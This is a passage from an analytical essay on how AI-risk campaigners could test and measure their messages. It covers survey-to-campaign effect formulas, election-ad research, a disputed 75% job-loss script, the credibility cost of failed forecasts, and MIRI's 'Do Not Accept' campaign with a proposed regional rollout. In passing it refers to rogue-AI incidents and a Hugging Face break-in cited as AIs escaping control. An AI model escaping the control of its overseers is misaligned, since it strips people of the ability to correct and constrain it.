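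Stating a "10% chance" might lower the average P(doom) but still raise donations, so a lower P(doom) alone would not count against using numbers. If the number lowered both, campaigners would do better to leave it out when speaking to people who are already worried.

The results would support the wording of Yudkowsky and Soares's title if "if built, will" raised treaty support as much as "will" and was as credible as "could". People who read the "if built, will" message might barely change their P(doom), because those like Ben, who expect governments to step in, could support a treaty more strongly and still give a low forecast.

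The five versions might also produce similar results. If none of them beat the control group, the text was probably too weak to test anything. If all of them beat it by similar amounts, the 95% margin of error on the gap between any two would be about 3.5 points. Campaigners could then rule out a large advantage for either "will" or "could", and would lose little by using whichever matched their beliefs.

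## From a test score to the effect of a campaign

Suppose the experiment with five versions showed that the "will" message raises support for a treaty by 5 points. A campaign using the message would probably raise support by much less, because most of its target audience would miss the message or forget it.

### From a survey to the public

For a campaign to change someone's mind, that person must come across the message, pay attention to it, remember it, and still believe it after hearing the other side. If the campaigner wants letters or votes, the person must also act. A rough formula covers the first three steps:

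campaign effect = survey effect × share who see the message and pay attention × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a message raises support by 5 points in a survey, 30% of the public see it and pay attention, and 30% of the effect lasts until Congress votes. The campaign then raises support by 5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45 points. In a city with a million adults, that is 4,500 new supporters instead of the 50,000 that the survey result alone would suggest.

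The formula assumes that people who see the message will respond like survey respondents, but often they won't. A video site tends to recommend films about AI to people who already watch them, and at Harvard the people who knew the subject best changed their views least.

The other side also advertises. In July, Wilkins (2026) reported in *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly* that AI companies were launching campaigns to win back the public. One strategist quoted in Marketing Brew's *How do you advertise AI to an increasingly skeptical public?* said recent campaigns aimed for "a couple notches above apathy". Leading the Future, a pro-AI network of election funds, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, while the Future of Life Institute's "Protect What's Human" advertising campaign cost $8 million, according to Combs (2026)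 in *'Protect what's human'*.

The number of people who act will be smaller still. If one in fifty of the 4,500 new supporters writes to a member of Congress, the campaign produces 90 letters. An office that normally gets no letters about superhuman AI might well notice 90.

A survey can also understate a campaign's effect. Participants usually see a message once and alone, while a campaign can repeat it for months, and people may discuss it or read about it in the news. The formula leaves out repetition, discussion and news coverage, so 0.45 points is neither a forecast nor an upper limit.

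### What election campaigns have learned

Election campaigns have tested far more messages than AI groups have. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 on Swayable, a message-testing platform. The campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. The researchers had the complete archive, not just the successes that campaigns like to publicise.

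Hewitt and colleagues found "small but meaningful variation" in how well the ads persuaded people. Common theories about what makes an ad persuasive were of limited use in predicting which ads would work, and their accuracy depended on the context. (*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects six points, none of which changes a conclusion.) "Certainty persuades" and "honesty about uncertainty persuades" are theories of the same kind, so a campaigner should expect each to hold only in some settings.

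In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published the results of 59 experiments that tested 49 political ads on 34,000 people. On average, the ads had small effects on how people rated candidates and whom they planned to vote for. The effects were similarly small for attack ads and positive ads, for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and inside and outside battleground states, so the small average was not the result of large effects in opposite directions cancelling out. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* lists eight errors in the paper and says the paper's conclusions still hold.

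Those participants saw the ads in a survey. Field experiments, in which campaigns contact voters in the ordinary way, give even less encouraging results. Kalla and Broockman examined 49 of them and found that campaign contact in general elections almost always fails to persuade meaningful numbers of voters. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomized field experiment with digital ads that were shown more than 1.1 million times, and found a small effect on precinct-level Democratic vote share.

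Persuasion also fades. Coppock and colleagues quote Kalla and Broockman's finding that by election day "any early persuasion has decayed", and cite two earlier studies in which effects disappeared rapidly. These findings don't give a rate of decay for warnings about AI, so the 30% in the example is a guess.

Studies of election ads may underestimate the effect of a campaign about AI. Voters choosing between a Republican and a Democrat can usually follow their party, but few people have a settled view on a treaty against superhuman AI. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?* describes a study of television ads from 2000 to 2018. The effects were small, but significantly larger in races below the top of the ticket, such as those for the House of Representatives. Ads about a little-known treaty may work more like ads for a House candidate than ads for a presidential candidate, and so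 have a larger effect. That advantage will shrink if the parties take opposite sides on AI.

Experience is a poor substitute for testing. Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?* quotes a paper by David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and two co-authors, who found that political professionals and laypeople "both perform barely better than chance at predicting persuasive effects". Grow Progress sells message tests and has an obvious reason to spread this finding, but its staff did not produce it. In its 2024 communications strategy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, said that several people had advised it to be more diplomatic and less bold. If AI campaigners predict persuasive effects no better than other professionals, neither that advice nor Soares's faith in bluntness is worth much without data.

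### Why small gains can justify a test

Even when ads differ little, a group can gain by testing several and using the best. It should expect to gain much less than the test results suggest. Suppose a group tests five films on 625 people each. The films' true effects on support for a treaty have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the sampling error for each film is about 0.5 / √625, or 2 points. On average, the film with the highest score will beat the mean of the five by about 2.6 points, but most of that lead is luck:

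expected true lead = 2.6 × 1² / (1² + 2²) ≈ 0.5 points

A group that advertised the 2.6 points would be exaggerating the gain fivefold. But half a point among 10 million viewers is 50,000 people, before the effect fades, and the test needed only 3,125 participants. If only 10,000 people watch the film, the gain is 50 people, and the group might do better to spend the money finding more viewers.

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing mainly benefits campaigns with enough money to show the winning ads widely. In the debate over AI, those could easily be the industry's campaigns.

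### Blue Rose Research and the 75% of jobs

A test finds the message that does best on the outcome it measures, which may not be the outcome the campaigner should care about. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a set of slides based partly on surveys from March 2026, illustrates this risk. The firm combined experiments on more than 1,000 videos, run between January 2025 and March 2026, and scored each video by how much it increased support for Democrats. Populist videos about AI scored higher than videos on other topics.

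The example script begins, "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs." It then promises a new job to anyone AI replaces, along with guaranteed healthcare and housing, and says corporations and billionaires will pay. The slides give no source for the projection. "Is projected to" is technically a hedge, but it makes the number sound like an official estimate.

The score can't show whether viewers of such a script liked the healthcare, the attack on billionaires or the forecast. It also can't show whether they came to believe the 75% figure, or how they would feel about the speaker if they learned the figure was wrong. A campaign that looks only at the score will choose a false number over a true one if the false one scores half a point higher.

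*Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, attacks the slides. It says the 75% figure has no credible basis, that mainstream economic research supports nothing close to it, and that Blue Rose was "optimizing disinformation". It also objects to questions that made people choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit.

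ITIF has its own position to defend. It argues that the way to lower prices is to raise productivity, which means that technology eliminates some jobs, and it recommends its own programme for displaced workers. Some of its criticism is weak. It accuses Blue Rose of priming respondents with talk of a "rigged" economy, but the wording it quotes comes from the summary at the front of the slides, and nothing there indicates that respondents saw it. It also complains that Blue Rose buried the finding that 44% of Americans are optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic. ITIF doesn't mention that, on the same slide, 39% are pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and only 18% optimistic.

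None of that justifies the 75% figure. The slides present the script as an example of the approach that works best, so a campaign that read them would have good reason to copy it. That would be true even if, as someone defending Blue Rose could say, the script is one example among many and testing a claim is different from broadcasting it.

An AI safety group that scored its messages only by their effect on P(doom) or concern would face the same temptation to use the highest-scoring forecast, even if no one there believed it. PauseAI's *Communication strategy* forbids vague or unverified information because the group "cannot afford to lose credibility".

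### Credibility after a failed forecast

A survey that ends after ten minutes can't record what people think of a campaigner years later. Suppose a campaigner gives Mona a forecast for 2030, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is right and a 50% chance that there is no danger. If everyone is still alive in 2031, she can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to trust him now.

| Forecast for 2030 | Chance of survival if he was right | Mona's trust in 2031 |
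|---|---|---|
| AI will kill everyone | 0% | 0% |
| 95% chance | 5% | about 5% |
| 10% chance | 90% | about 47% |

When nothing happens, "almost certainly" costs the campaigner nearly as much as "will", while the 10% forecast costs him very little. (If the categorical forecast comes true, nobody will be around to give him credit for it.)

A prediction without a date can't be proved wrong by a passing deadline, though listeners may slowly lose patience. A conditional claim like the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is proved wrong only if someone builds superhuman AI and humanity survives.

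Real listeners may be less careful than Mona and remember a 10% forecast as "he said AI would kill us all". Some campaigners already worry about this with *AI 2027*, a scenario that described its timing as uncertain. Many people who have heard of it know only the year in the title, so it could lose credibility in 2028 over a prediction it never firmly made.

### Journalists, officials and rare reactions

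Message tests usually recruit the general public, but journalists and officials may decide whether the public hears the message. Some journalists dislike the confident tone. Weiss-Blatt, writing for the technology site Techdirt about the documentary *The AI Doc*, approvingly quotes a critic who mocked the "calm confidence" with which its speakers predict extinction. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and argues that the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Changing "will" to "could" might satisfy the first critic, but probably not Ball.

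Cautious wording can win support from people who would reject a blunter text. In an open letter, employees of the leading AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI development could outrun human control, and asked the US government to support work on ways to slow it down if necessary. The letter drew 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi partly credits the decision not to spell out the full threat, although he would have been more explicit himself. The employees also asked for very little, so the letter's success doesn't show how much the cautious wording helped.

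Salience is hard to measure in a survey experiment because questions about AI make everyone think about it, including the control group. A message could raise support for a treaty and still leave AI far down voters' list of important issues, where it was even after Coxon's resignation.

Dangerous reactions are too rare to find with a survey. If one viewer in a million reacts dangerously, a test with 10,000 people has about a 1% chance of including one such person, while a campaign with 50 million viewers would reach about 50. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Transformer reports that police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their book's website, in *Are you saying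 we should panic?*, that acts of extreme panic don't yield good results. We can't tell from one case which message, if any, contributed to the attack, or whether a hedged warning would have been safer.

### When events do more than messages

Several people who follow AI policy think events have moved opinion more than arguments have. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, Dean credits Mythos, an Anthropic model with extraordinary hacking abilities, with changing minds in Washington. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says Coxon's resignation got lawmakers' attention. MIRI has warned about extinction for over two decades, but in its updates it links the start of a global conversation to Coxon's resignation, calls from inside the industry for a slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI.

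None of them can observe what would have happened without the event, and Miotti and MIRI both campaign on the issue. Still, their accounts fit Engagious's finding that the Hugging Face break-in made catastrophe believable. Messages could still matter, because earlier warnings may have shaped how people interpreted the events. A group could also prepare a message and release it after the next incident, when the same words might have a much larger effect than they did in the test.

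### MIRI's "Do Not Accept" campaign

In November 2026, MIRI launched a campaign that parodies the terms and conditions people accept without reading. Its website, *Do not accept*, says that AI companies are deciding everyone's future and lists what they have signed the public up for. The first item is "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control", with a report on the Hugging Face break-in. A later one is "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone." Visitors can add their name and town to say they do not accept.

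"Very likely" makes this a probabilistic claim, though only just. It has no date, so it can't be proved wrong on a particular day. The evidence cited is weaker than the claim. The CAIS statement, which comes first, gives no probability, and the Politico poll of September 2026 measured what Americans believe about the danger, not how large it is. The format also presents the claim as the AI companies' own words, which might confuse a reader who takes the page literally.

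rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, reports that MIRI made the campaign with Don't Panic and plans to show its film in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York. Cinemas should help with attention, since the audience can't scroll past.

The post's author doubts the film will convince anyone new to the subject, because it says superintelligence threatens everything we love but doesn't explain why. It mainly persuades viewers that extinction would be bad, which they already believed. The word "superintelligence" may also confuse people, because Donald Trump uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of murderous machines from films, and that an emotional appeal can come before the arguments. Another commenter, Seth Herd, thought almost any advertising was better than none, because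 a lack of ads suggests that few people care.

The criticism that the film gives no reasons seems the most serious. If the film leaves out the Hugging Face break-in, people who never visit the website will miss the most persuasive evidence.

A web search in November 2026 found no published pre-test or results for the campaign. Not running a pre-test would fit MIRI's general approach. In a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, an employee wrote that MIRI wants to try many unusual things "without exhaustive justification of each one". This is reasonable for cheap experiments but harder to defend for a cinema campaign, which costs far more than a survey test.

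### Measuring the campaign region by region

We can't tell from the number of people who sign how many signed because of the film. On 3 October, more than 60 online creators launched Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow down AI, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports. In mid-November, Anthropic went public and OpenAI and Google released new models, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Any of these events could have sent people to MIRI's website or changed their opinions.

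A staggered rollout would solve most of this problem. MIRI could pick 40 metropolitan areas and randomly assign ten to get the film in week 1, ten in week 3, ten in week 5 and ten in week 7. In week 4, analysts would compare the 20 areas that already had the film with the 20 that didn't. National news reaches both groups, so it couldn't explain a difference between them.

Opinion surveys would be of little use for measuring a campaign's effect. Detecting a rise in support from 60% to 60.45% would take about 185,000 people in each group, and even more because people in the same area tend to resemble one another. Counting actions is cheaper. Coppock, Green and Porter, for example, used vote totals instead of interviews. MIRI's website already asks for each signer's town, so MIRI could count signatures by area. MIRI also asks supporters to contact their representatives and to pledge to march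 in Washington if 100,000 others do, and it could count those actions by area too.

Suppose weekly signatures per area have a standard deviation of 30. With 20 areas in each group,

smallest reliable rise = 2.8 × 30 × √(2 / 20) ≈ 27 signatures per area

Counting signatures from the same areas before the film starts would make the comparison more precise. MIRI would also need to keep the film offline at first, because people in the waiting areas could otherwise watch it at home. The outdoor ads are harder to evaluate because New York is a single city and can't be randomized. Once all 40 areas have the film, no comparison group remains, so measuring how long the effect lasts would require withholding the film from some areas for several months.

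The same design could compare certain and hedged wording. The film could say "this will very likely kill everyone" in half of the areas and "this could kill everyone" in the other half. But if the whole film adds only 30 signatures per area, a change of wording is unlikely to add or remove 27, the difference that 40 areas can detect. Detecting half that difference would take 160 areas. MIRI would do better to compare the wordings in a survey first, and use the regional rollout to find out whether the film adds any signatures.
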